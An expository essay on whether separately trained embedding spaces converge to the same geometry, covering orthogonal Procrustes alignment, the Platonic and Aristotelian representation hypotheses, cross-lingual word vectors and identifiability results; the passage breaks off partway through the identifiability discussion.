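# Do all well-trained embedding spaces become isomorphic?

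## What it means for two embedding spaces to be isomorphic

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an item, such as a word, a sentence or an image. The numbers are coordinates, so each item becomes a point. A model's embedding space is the set of all the points it produces, together with the distances and angles between them. Items with related meanings are usually close together. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give the example of *cat*, which lies close to *kitten* and far from *truck*, in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*.

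The isomorphic embedding hypothesis holds that embedding spaces from separate training runs take on the same arrangement of points once each model has had enough data, training and capacity, so that a simple map such as a rotation carries one space onto the other. Researchers have made claims of this kind about word embeddings in different languages since 2013, and more recently about image models and language models. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research that finds similar representations even in models trained on entirely different types of data. The claim has no settled name, and its versions differ a good deal in strength.

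In mathematics, "isomorphic" requires an invertible correspondence between two objects. *IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers in natural language processing use the word more loosely to mean "geometrically similar", and describe some pairs of spaces as more isomorphic than others. A claim that two embedding spaces are isomorphic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of map between them.

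### How training turns items into vectors

Word embeddings usually come from predicting context. In the skip-gram method, which Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) describe in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, the model goes through a text one word at a time and predicts the words within a few places on either side. Every word has two vectors, one for its turns as the given word and one for its turns as a neighbour. The predicted probability depends on the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

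P(neighbour i, given word j) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) / Σₗ exp(uₗ · vⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Training shifts the vectors a little at a time to raise the probability of the neighbours that occur in the text. *School* and *university* occur in similar contexts, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions and they end up close together.

Other models learn from matching pairs, such as two crops of one photograph or an image and its caption. Training raises the dot product of matching pairs and lowers that of random pairs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised learner of this kind, whose matching pairs are observations that occur close together in time. At the optimum, the dot product of two items equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is log [P(a,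 b) / (P(a) P(b))], which measures how much more often two items occur together than chance would predict. It is zero for items that occur together as often as chance predicts and about 1.39 for items that do so four times as often.

In both methods, the training objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so the axes are arbitrary. Rotating every vector in a trained space by the same matrix Q leaves every prediction unchanged, because (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v. The rotated space is therefore exactly as good a solution as the original. The random numbers at the start of training largely determine which of these solutions a run reaches. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that even two runs of the same algorithm on the same data will give *cat* vectors that point in different directions. The third entry of *cat* in one space has no special relation to the third entry in the other, but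 the position of *cat* relative to all the other words can be the same in both.

### Why the algebraic sense is too weak

In linear algebra, two vector spaces are isomorphic if an invertible linear map takes one onto the other. Any two real vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, because pairing the basis vectors of one with those of the other defines such a map. A 300-dimensional space of English word vectors is in this sense isomorphic to a 300-dimensional space of random vectors, both before and after training.

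The hypothesis is substantive because it concerns corresponding points. Suppose row i of a matrix X holds the English vector for *dog*, row i of a matrix Y holds the Spanish vector for *perro*, and thousands of other translation pairs are matched the same way. A single map must then take every English vector to the vector for its translation, which would be impossible if the vectors were random.

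Finding a linear map that fits can be too easy when there are few word pairs. If 300 words have linearly independent vectors in each of two 300-dimensional spaces, an invertible linear map exists that fits all 300 pairs, whatever the words are. A real test needs more pairs than dimensions and, preferably, pairs that were not used to fit the map. Mikolov and colleagues fitted their maps on the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language and tested them on the next 1,000.

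### Four claims of different strength

With corresponding points in place, "the same arrangement" can still mean several things. The table runs roughly from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Claim | Condition | What the two spaces share |
|---|---|---|
| Same up to an orthogonal map | XW = Y for some rotation or reflection W | All distances, angles and neighbours |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | XA = Y for some invertible matrix A | Linear relations among items, such as one vector being the sum of two others |
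| Same neighbour graph | Every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both spaces | Who is near whom, for that k |
| Partial neighbour overlap | Items share more of their k nearest neighbours than chance would give | Part of the local structure |

The orthogonal claim implies all the others. An orthogonal matrix is invertible and preserves every distance, so it also preserves the neighbour graph. An identical neighbour graph in turn implies full neighbour overlap, and so partial overlap. Researchers can check the orthogonal claim without finding a map, because an orthogonal W with XW = Y exists exactly when every pair of items has the same dot product in both spaces. Equal distances alone would also allow a shift of the whole cloud of points, which researchers usually rule out by subtracting the average vector from each space.

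Neither the linear claim nor the neighbour-graph claim implies the other, so evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other. A linear map can stretch one direction so much that points' nearest neighbours change, and two spaces can have the same nearest neighbours even when no linear map relates them.

All of these claims have had defenders. Ziyin and Chuang, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, assert the orthogonal version for a simplified class of networks without nonlinear steps. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, use the graph version, in which two spaces are isomorphic if their nearest-neighbour graphs connect the same words in the same way. It is a demanding standard: only one in ten of their samples of frequent English nouns met it when they compared the nouns with their Spanish translations.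 A group at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, defends a neighbourhood claim as the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis", according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*

### A worked example

A two-dimensional embedding space might have *dog* at (1, 0), *cat* at (0.8, 0.6) and *car* at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is their dot product. The cosine is 0.8 for *dog* and *cat*, 0.6 for *cat* and *car*, and 0 for *dog* and *car*.

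Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees anticlockwise moves *dog* to (0, 1), *cat* to (−0.6, 0.8) and *car* to (−1, 0). The pairwise cosines are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0, but the cosine between each word's old and new vectors is 0. Anyone who compared the two spaces axis by axis would conclude that they have nothing in common.

If *cat* moves in the rotated space while *dog* and *car* stay where they are, no rotation or reflection can map the first space onto the second, because the cosines have changed. No other linear map can either. In the first space, *cat* equals 0.8 times *dog* plus 0.6 times *car*. A linear map would preserve that relation, but the moved *cat* no longer satisfies it.

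| Second space | Cosine of *dog* and *cat* | Cosine of *cat* and *car* | Smallest squared error under an orthogonal map | Words that keep their nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| *Cat* moved to (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.086 | 3 of 3 |
| *Cat* moved to (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.054 | 2 of 3 |

In the last two rows, moving *cat* towards *dog* produces the larger error but changes no nearest neighbours. Moving *cat* towards *car* produces a smaller error but makes *car* the nearest neighbour of *cat*. So although exact agreement on distances guarantees agreement on neighbours, approximate agreement does not, and two measures can rank the same pairs of spaces in opposite orders.

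An invertible linear map can change a word's nearest neighbour. In the same three-word example, tripling the second coordinate of each word in the first space moves *cat* to (0.8, 1.8) and *car* to (0, 3) but leaves *dog* in place. The cosine of *cat* with *dog* falls to 0.41 and its cosine with *car* rises to 0.91, so the nearest neighbour of *cat* changes from *dog* to *car*.

### Finding the best rotation

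The errors in the table come from the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which takes its name from the figure in Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed. Given X and Y, with corresponding items in corresponding rows, the task is to find

min ‖XW − Y‖ over all orthogonal W

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Marchisio and colleagues credit the solution to Peter Schönemann, who published it in 1966. It takes three steps:

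1. Compute the square matrix XᵀY.
2. Find its singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries.
3. Drop Σ and set W = UVᵀ.

We can see why this works by expanding the squared error into ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on W, because an orthogonal map preserves lengths, so the best W maximizes the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into the sum of the singular values in Σ, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of VᵀWᵀU. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which happens at W = UVᵀ.

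For the last row of the table, XᵀY has rows (−0.64, 1.48) and (−1.48, 0.36), and its singular values are 1.9866 and 0.9866. Since X and Y each contain three vectors of length 1, the smallest squared error is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.9732, or about 0.054. The best W is a rotation by 95.4 degrees, which spreads this error over all three words. A rotation by exactly 90 degrees would fit *dog* and *car* perfectly, but the squared error on *cat* would be 0.080.

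Only the leftover error is informative about the two spaces. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) points out that rotating either space first changes the best W but not this error. The entries of W depend on the arbitrary axes of the two training runs.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if the two tables of pairwise dot products differ by at most ε, some orthogonal map aligns the spaces with an error of order √ε. Small differences therefore guarantee a good fit, but the bound rises quickly with ε. A difference of 0.01 gives a bound of order 0.1.

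### The hypothesis, stated precisely

Let X and Y hold the embeddings of the same items, or of paired examples, from two separate training runs. Subtract the average from each space and bring both to a common scale. (If one space has fewer dimensions, add zeros to its vectors.) Then choose a class of maps and a tolerated error ε. The hypothesis is true for that class and that error if there is some level of resources beyond which any two runs have a map W in the class with

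‖XW − Y‖ / ‖Y‖ ≤ ε

and the inequality also holds for items that played no part in the choice of W. A neighbourhood version puts the missing share of common neighbours in place of the ratio. The limit version is stronger. It requires such a level of resources for every ε, however small, so that the error shrinks to nothing as resources grow.

How easy the hypothesis is to satisfy depends on the resources it requires (training data, training duration and model capacity) and the kind of map it allows between the spaces. Someone who never specifies what resources are sufficient can blame every failure on too little training, and then no result counts against the hypothesis. If the map can be any nonlinear function, almost any two sets of distinct points will match.

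Most published work is vague about the third quantity, the tolerated error. Huh and colleagues report that the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between language models and vision models rises to 0.16, where 1 is full agreement, and they leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. The overlap expected by chance between two unrelated arrangements is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items. For ten neighbours among a thousand, that is about 1%, so a score can be far above chance and still far below isomorphism.

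Work on word embeddings has its own measures of the degree of isomorphism. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, use three:

- Relational similarity is the correlation between the two spaces' lists of pairwise cosines. Isomorphic spaces in the orthogonal sense score 1, but so do spaces in which all cosines have shrunk by the same factor.
- Gromov-Hausdorff distance is the worst gap between nearest neighbours that remains after the best distance-preserving map. In practice researchers approximate it.
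- Eigenvector similarity compares the eigenvalues of matrices built from the two nearest-neighbour graphs. Identical graphs have identical eigenvalues, but, as Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić note, different graphs can have them too.

These scores depend heavily on how the vectors are preprocessed, so an error tolerance means little unless the preprocessing is also stated. For one pair of English and Spanish spaces, Vulić and colleagues found a Gromov-Hausdorff distance of 1.32 on the raw vectors and 0.15 after scaling and centring.

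### Where the claim comes from

The idea began with an observation about translation. Mikolov and colleagues projected the English and Spanish vectors for some numbers and animals onto two dimensions, rotated the plots by hand and saw similar shapes. They suggested that a linear map, "a rotation and scaling", might capture the relation, reasoning that languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. Their results are evidence that one can predict Spanish vectors from English ones, which is a weaker claim than isomorphism. The best map from English to Spanish went from 800 dimensions to 200, so it discards information and has no inverse, and the opposite direction needed a separate map from 800 dimensions to 300.

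Antonio Valerio Miceli Barone (2016) turned the observation into a conjecture in *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*. He treated each language as a random process that produces vectors and then encodes them as words. If people use two languages to convey similar information in similar contexts, he proposed, the two processes should be "approximately isomorphic", and a learner should in principle be able to find the correspondence from separate texts without a dictionary. His English-Italian map gave the correct translation for *computer* but not for *France*, and he wrote that more experiments were needed to determine whether the method had hit a fundamental limit, particularly across language families.

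Neither paper explicitly made isomorphism depend on training resources. Vulić and colleagues did in 2020, arguing that word embeddings become nearly isomorphic only with sufficient training. In their tests, even two English spaces failed to match perfectly when one was trained on too little text. They also wrote that isomorphic embeddings are reasonable to expect, given enough data, if languages reflect the world, but that non-isomorphic embeddings could easily arise if languages impose their own structure on how speakers conceive of the world.

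Huh and colleagues extended the idea beyond language in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They describe each space by its kernel, the dot products between all pairs of items. Rotating a space doesn't change its kernel. Their main experiments test partial neighbour overlap, the weakest claim in the table above, but their mathematical argument concerns the strongest claim.

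Ramidi and Scharp state that argument as a limit: with unlimited data and capacity, the embeddings from separate image, text or audio encoders differ only by an orthogonal rotation. Rotating a space does not change its kernel, so the kernels agree. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, then images and texts have the same co-occurrence statistics and hence the same pointwise mutual information. Two ideal learners will both reproduce it in their dot products, so their kernels can differ only by a constant. Centring removes that constant, and equal dot products guarantee an orthogonal map. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the claim that separately trained spaces share some structure, and take no position on whether the shared part is growing. Huh and colleagues concede that their proof strictly needs the one-to-one correspondence between events and observations.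 Captions do not provide it, since a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture.

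## Three views on whether enough resources produce isomorphism

Researchers hold roughly three views on what happens to separately trained embedding spaces as data, training and model size grow. Some expect the spaces to converge on one geometry. Others expect lasting differences, because languages, media and training objectives differ in ways that more data will not remove. A third group expects the spaces to match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. All three groups accept that trained spaces share some structure, but they disagree about how much.

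### One world behind the data

The case for convergence starts from the fact that photographs, sentences and sound recordings all record the same world. Huh and colleagues treat an image and its caption as two projections of a single event, and argue that a model which captures the statistics of either one well enough must capture something about the event itself. Two good models of the same thing should then resemble each other. On their project page, they give the example that the similarity between the words *apple* and *orange* in a text model should roughly equal the similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange in a vision model. For the same reason, Mikolov and Miceli Barone expected word spaces in different languages to match.

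The idea resembles convergent realism, an older view in the philosophy of science that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth. In machine learning, Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality. Networks could share a representation without this being true, since their representations might also match because the networks share a bias.

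Convergence in this sense requires a simple transformation between two models' embedding spaces, not just equal performance. According to *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), two models may agree on many tasks even when their embedding spaces are related only by complicated distortions that vary from sample to sample.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training might push different networks towards the same representation.

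The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Each training example and each objective rules out some representations. A network that only has to separate cats from cars can arrange the animals in almost any way, but fewer arrangements work if it must also distinguish cats from kittens and answer questions about their diet. Hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. A single objective can include many tasks. Predicting the next word, for example, may require grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in the next.

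We can see the narrowing with *dog*, *cat* and *car* on a circle of radius 1, if we count two arrangements as the same whenever a rotation or reflection relates them. If training requires only that *dog* and *cat* have a cosine of 0.8, *car* can be anywhere on the circle. Also requiring a cosine of 0.6 between *cat* and *car* leaves two arrangements, one with *dog* and *car* at right angles and one with them almost parallel, at a cosine of 0.96. Adding the requirement that *dog* and *car* have a cosine of 0 leaves only the first. But real tasks seldom require exact cosines. If the task is only to place *dog* closer to *cat* than to *car*, a range of arrangements satisfies it. How much training narrows the possible arrangements therefore depends on how tightly the tasks constrain the vectors, as well as on how many tasks there are.

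The capacity hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to reach a shared representation. Suppose that some representation is the best for a given objective. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks of different designs will learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so both are more likely to be able to compute the best representation. This can hold even if the networks are trained on different objectives, provided that the best solutions are similar. But the argument assumes that a best representation exists, and does not show that there is only one. If several geometries are equally good, larger networks can compute all of them, so two such networks could still learn different ones.

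Two networks can give identical answers on the training data and still represent the inputs differently. The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses this gap. Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks are biased towards simple fits to the data, and that this bias gets stronger as the networks grow. Part of it comes from deliberate techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and part appears without them. The argument for convergence depends heavily on this third pressure, because greater capacity alone widens the choice of solutions. It also requires that the same solutions be simple for networks of different designs.

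Some mathematical work supports giving simplicity this role. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) represents a network's model of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that takes an action, emits an output and moves to a new state. Different machines can behave identically. For example, one machine in the paper emits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on using two states, and another does the same using four. Merging the four states in pairs turns the second machine into the first.

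Such a reduction is not always possible. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations with no approximate structural map between them. A reduction is possible for linear transducers, whose states are vectors, if each is the smallest that produces its behaviour. When the behaviours of several such machines are close enough to a given reference behaviour, the machines all map onto a common form, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for the smallest predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and output determine the next state.

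The theorem only partly supports convergence in the orthogonal sense, because the smallest linear machines for a given behaviour are unique up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch distances. It also applies to neural networks only if they contain such machines, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear transducers inside a modern model.

*Social-JEPA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that learn by predicting the embedding of one part of their input from that of another. If two such models reach the optimum in the same environment, both should capture whatever is predictable there, each in its own coordinates, so an approximately invertible linear map should connect their embedding spaces.

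### Finding the shared structure without pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". It concerns networks that share an objective and a modality but differ in architecture and training data. They conjecture that such networks converge so far that one can learn to translate between their embeddings without knowing any matching items. This is stronger than saying that a map between the spaces exists, since a map might exist and still be impossible to find without them. Miceli Barone hoped for the same result for words in 2016, and the hypothesis extends the idea to whole passages of text.

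With paired examples, a researcher knows which points in the two spaces correspond and only has to fit a map. Without them, the researcher has two unlabelled sets of points and must work out the matching from their shapes. This is possible for *dog*, *cat* and *car* because their cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 are different. The point involved in both the 0.8 and the 0.6 must be *cat*, and the other two can be identified by their cosines with it. If *cat* had a cosine of 0.7 with each of the other words, the geometry would not distinguish *dog* from *car*. Two spaces can therefore be perfectly isomorphic and still leave the matching ambiguous. Successful translation without pairs is evidence that the spaces share a shape and that this shape is irregular enough for its points to be told apart.

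In other respects the conjecture is more modest than its name suggests. It covers one modality and one objective at a time, so it does not extend to the relation between images and captions. Jha and colleagues train a nonlinear network as their translator, so its success would not by itself establish that a rotation relates the two spaces.

### Why differences might last

The simplest reason to doubt full convergence is that languages divide up the world differently. The Spanish word *dedo* covers both fingers and toes, so Spanish has one point where English has two, and no map can send one point to two places. The best compromise puts *dedo* halfway between *finger* and *toe*, missing each by half the distance between them. More Spanish text may improve the vector for *dedo*, but that one vector will still cover both meanings.

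Vulić and colleagues, who take the example from Vossen's 2002 comparison of lexical databases, call such cases relatively rare but explain why it is hard to know how rare. Direct surveys of speakers of different languages are limited in scope. Large-scale studies have mostly relied on the same kind of word statistics that produce embeddings, so the evidence is partly circular. A few mismatches like *dedo* would barely weaken the claim that two languages match closely on average, but they contradict the limit version of the hypothesis, which requires the error to vanish.

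Differences in content are larger between media. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and the word *apple* does not specify whether the fruit is red or green. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that two models cannot converge to the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information.

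Their fallback position is that agreement will rise only to a cap, which depends on how much information the two kinds of input share and on each model's capacity. They leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They suggest it might not, because CLIP does very well on many purely visual tasks even though its training on images and captions preserves only what the two have in common.

Models trained on the same input can also differ because their objectives differ. Training a model to give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings discourages it from recording where in the frame an object was, which a robot would need to know to reach for a cup. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that have to do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts that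 don't reflect reality in general. They add that some fields have so far converged less than others. Robotics, for instance, has no standard way of representing the state of the world, which they attribute partly to expensive, slow hardware that limits the training data.

### The Umwelt argument

Huh and colleagues treat these differences as limits on a trend towards convergence. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) see them as evidence for a different picture, drawn from biology. In 1934 Uexküll and Kriszat described each organism as living in its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature, and a bat's consists of echoes. The two may overlap only a little, and neither is a defective copy of some complete world. Koepke and colleagues also cite the psychologist James Gibson's related idea that what an animal perceives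 depends on what it can do in its surroundings.

Koepke and colleagues think image models and language models have overlapping Umwelten. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose as the nearest neighbour. Given the caption, a language model may pick a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both choices are reasonable, but they conflict. This conflict is easy to miss in a small collection, where there may be only one other car to choose. Koepke and colleagues accept that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories, which they say is to be expected from overlapping internet data, but they see no evidence of a shared arrangement within those categories.

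A defender of convergence can answer that captions are too short. In reply, Koepke and colleagues distinguish an informational ceiling from an organisational gap. A caption that omits the pose of the car creates an informational ceiling, which a longer caption should raise. An organisational gap exists when both models encode the pose and the make but weight them differently in computing similarity. In their experiments, longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement soon stopped. Vision models agreed closely with each other on fine detail, as did language models. This consistency within each kind makes it hard to attribute the remaining gap to noise or missing description.

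They also point out that writing out an image's pixel values as text would trivially produce a perfect one-to-one correspondence. No information would be lost, but the text would lack the properties that make language useful. Such a correspondence would not be evidence that ordinary language and ordinary images lead to the same organisation.

A weakness of the analogy with animals is that a tick has few senses and few needs, which makes it the sort of special-purpose system that Huh and colleagues exclude. They could accept that ticks and bats perceive the world differently and still expect general-purpose models to converge. The caption experiments tested present-day models, so they are better evidence that a gap exists now than that it is permanent.

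### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) of EPFL take a position in between. They propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge to "shared *local neighborhood relationships*". They call this view "Aristotelian" after Aristotle's *Categories*, which deals with relations among things. When they corrected similarity scores for chance and model size, the apparent convergence of whole geometries largely disappeared, but agreement on neighbours remained.

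On this view, the same items are near each other in each model's embedding space, but even these short distances differ between models. An underground map similarly shows which station comes next but distorts the distances between stations.

Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because matching geometries would imply matching neighbourhoods. As the example of the moved *cat* showed, this is guaranteed only when the geometries match exactly.

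Gröger and colleagues write that it is an open question why neighbours should converge when distances do not. One possible reason is that many uses of embeddings depend only on rank. A search engine that returns the ten closest documents gives the same results however close they are, as long as their order stays the same. This cannot be the full explanation, because the best solution for the idealised learner that Huh and colleagues analyse fixes every dot product up to a constant, so such learners would converge on more than neighbours. If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, real models must either fall well short of that optimum or learn from data that violate the one-to-one assumption behind it.

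Koepke and colleagues dispute that the shared neighbourhoods are local. The evidence for them comes from the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, or about 1%. In a collection of a million, the same share would be 10,000 items, enough to include most of a broad category. They argue that this is the same coarse agreement they already accept, and that it breaks down once the neighbourhoods become fine-grained.

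### What counts as sufficient resources

Defenders of convergence can blame almost any failure on a lack of resources. If Quechua word vectors match English ones badly, for example, they can say there was too little Quechua text. Vulić and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the Spanish training text down to the amounts available for smaller languages. Spanish then no longer matched English well, so differences between languages can't be the whole explanation.

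The claim that enough resources produce isomorphism is useless unless someone can say when the resources are sufficient. Vulić and colleagues ask whether all good word vector spaces are isomorphic, and attribute most failures to "degenerate" spaces. If a good space were defined as one that matches other spaces, the claim would be true by definition. They avoid this circularity by controlling the size of the text and the length of training directly, and by scoring their English vectors on a separate test of word similarity. But they found that isomorphism kept increasing after training losses and translation scores had levelled off, so there is no obvious point at which to call training complete and test the claim.

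Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision models had stopped rising for recent language models. One could object that the vision model was now the weaker of the two. The researchers found the same pattern with four sizes of the vision model DINOv2, but they leave scaling both models together to future work. Huh and colleagues expect full agreement only when "the input signals are sufficiently high information and the models are sufficiently high capacity". Without independent measures of information and capacity, any low score is compatible with that statement.

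*Social-JEPA* is more explicit about its conditions. The two models must learn from the same distribution of environments and pick up the same predictive factors. The paired states must not be too noisy, and the representations must not collapse into a few directions. Researchers can check some of these separately. Finally, optimisation must not push the models into "incompatible nonlinear coordinates". This last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a researcher would infer incompatible coordinates if no linear map fitted.

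The answer depends on the kind of match as much as on the resources. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its defenders specify what they are comparing and which transformations they allow. Allowing any invertible linear map makes the test too easy when there are few items. If only maps that preserve absolute distances are allowed, models with different widths, objectives and tokenizers will generally fail. Existing tests fall in between, usually ignoring rotation and overall scale, but Yao and colleagues complain that the similarity measure determines the allowed transformations by default. They add that two models may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another, so the claim must also specify the inputs.

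Another difficulty with the limit version is that no finite experiment can contradict a claim about unlimited resources, because the error might always start falling at the next step. An experiment can, however, test the trend. In the invented figures below, two pairs of spaces begin identically.

| Training data | Error that falls by a quarter at each step | Error that levels off at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
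| Starting amount | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 times as much | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 times | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 times | 0.169 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 times | 0.127 | 0.213 |

After the first increase in resources, both pairs have become more isomorphic, and a researcher who stopped there might report support for convergence in either case. Only the longer series shows that one pair's deviation from isomorphism is heading for zero and the other's is not. A rising similarity score is therefore only weak evidence for the limit claim. A curve measured at several levels of resources and extrapolated to zero is better evidence, and the next measurement can then confirm or contradict the extrapolation.

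For such a test to be fair, researchers have to choose the resource levels, the permitted map, the measure of error and the way to rank models before they see the results. The benchmark used for ranking can change the answer. Koepke and colleagues found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models partly persisted when they measured ability by next-word prediction and commonsense language tests, but not when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

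The test also needs controls within a single language or modality. For example, comparing two English spaces trained on separate samples of text shows how much mismatch comes from chance and limited data alone. If the two English spaces match poorly, a poor match between English and Spanish can't be attributed to the difference in language. If they match closely but English and Spanish do not, with the same amounts of text and training, scarcity is no longer a convincing explanation. The samples have to be separate because models trained on the same documents would match more closely than the amount of data warrants.

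Under these conditions, the three views predict different results. If whole geometries converge, the error between languages or modalities should fall to the control's level, and both should approach zero. If differences persist, the error should level off above the control's. If only neighbourhoods converge, the error under the best rotation should level off while neighbour overlap keeps rising, including in large collections.

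### The cruxes

Whether enough resources produce isomorphism depends largely on whether optimal training determines the geometry. Inside a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the attention step compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their dot products. Doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key leaves the dot products and the model's output unchanged, but it changes the angles among the keys. Yao and colleagues use transformations of this kind to show that the geometry of keys is not a property of what the model computes. This change does not affect the main stream of vectors, from which researchers usually take embeddings, so the example does not refute convergence there. It does show that perfect performance can leave a geometry undetermined. In such cases, no amount of data will select one geometry, and only a preference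 for simple solutions or some other feature of training could.

People also disagree about how many of the known failures are due to a lack of data. Vulić and colleagues trained Basque and Spanish embeddings on similar amounts of text on similar topics, with the inflections removed from both. Basque still aligned less well with English than Spanish did, and they suggest that the remaining structural differences between the languages may be responsible. The controls removed much of the original gap, which sceptics of convergence have to explain. To account for the rest, defenders have to find some other shortage in the Basque data.

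If two models' embedding spaces have the same overall geometry up to a rotation, a few thousand paired examples are enough to find that rotation, which will then map every other item correctly. If the spaces share only neighbourhoods, a rotation fitted on one set of items can map the rest incorrectly, so translation needs a more flexible method or many more pairs.

Finally, even complete agreement between models would not establish its cause. Huh and colleagues take it as a sign that models are approaching a statistical model of reality, but they concede that it could have other causes. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and the available hardware favours some designs over others. Many models also learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Agreement between models whose data and designers had little in common would be stronger evidence for the first explanation.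 Huh and colleagues also predict that if images and text lead to one representation, adding sentences to the training data should produce a better vision model, and adding images should produce a better language model. Researchers can test this without an alignment score.

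## Does successful training force a single geometry?

Whether two perfectly trained models have embedding spaces with the same geometry is partly a mathematical question. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Neural networks are almost never identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Their embeddings can still be identifiable in a looser sense, meaning that any two optimal solutions are related by a particular kind of map. Several theorems now guarantee such a map, some only a linear one and others a rotation, but each makes at least one assumption that real training violates.

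### Equal predictions leave only a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that turn an input x into an embedding f(x), assign a vector g(y) to every possible answer y, and compute

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x) · g(yₖ))

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. Their input is the text so far, and their answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one. BERT, which fills in missing words, also has this form, and so do image classifiers if f(x) is the last layer before the class scores.

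Suppose that a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities as the first for every input and answer. Four steps then show that a linear map relates their embeddings:

1. Choose a reference answer y₀ and divide the probability of another answer y by the probability of y₀. The denominators cancel and leave exp(f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)]). Since the probabilities are equal, this ratio is the same in both models.
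2. Take logarithms, which gives f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)].
3. Repeat this for M different answers, where M is the number of dimensions. Put the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences into L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. Multiply both sides by the inverse of L′ᵀ. The result is f′(x) = Af(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

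The matrix A contains only answer vectors, so the same A works for every input.

The argument requires both L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. There must be at least M + 1 answers, and their vectors must differ in M independent directions. If a model with two-dimensional embeddings has only the answers *cat* and *dog*, its predictions depend only on the part of f(x) that lies along g(*cat*) − g(*dog*), and the rest of f(x) can be anything. Language models satisfy the condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048-dimensional embeddings has too few answers to satisfy it.

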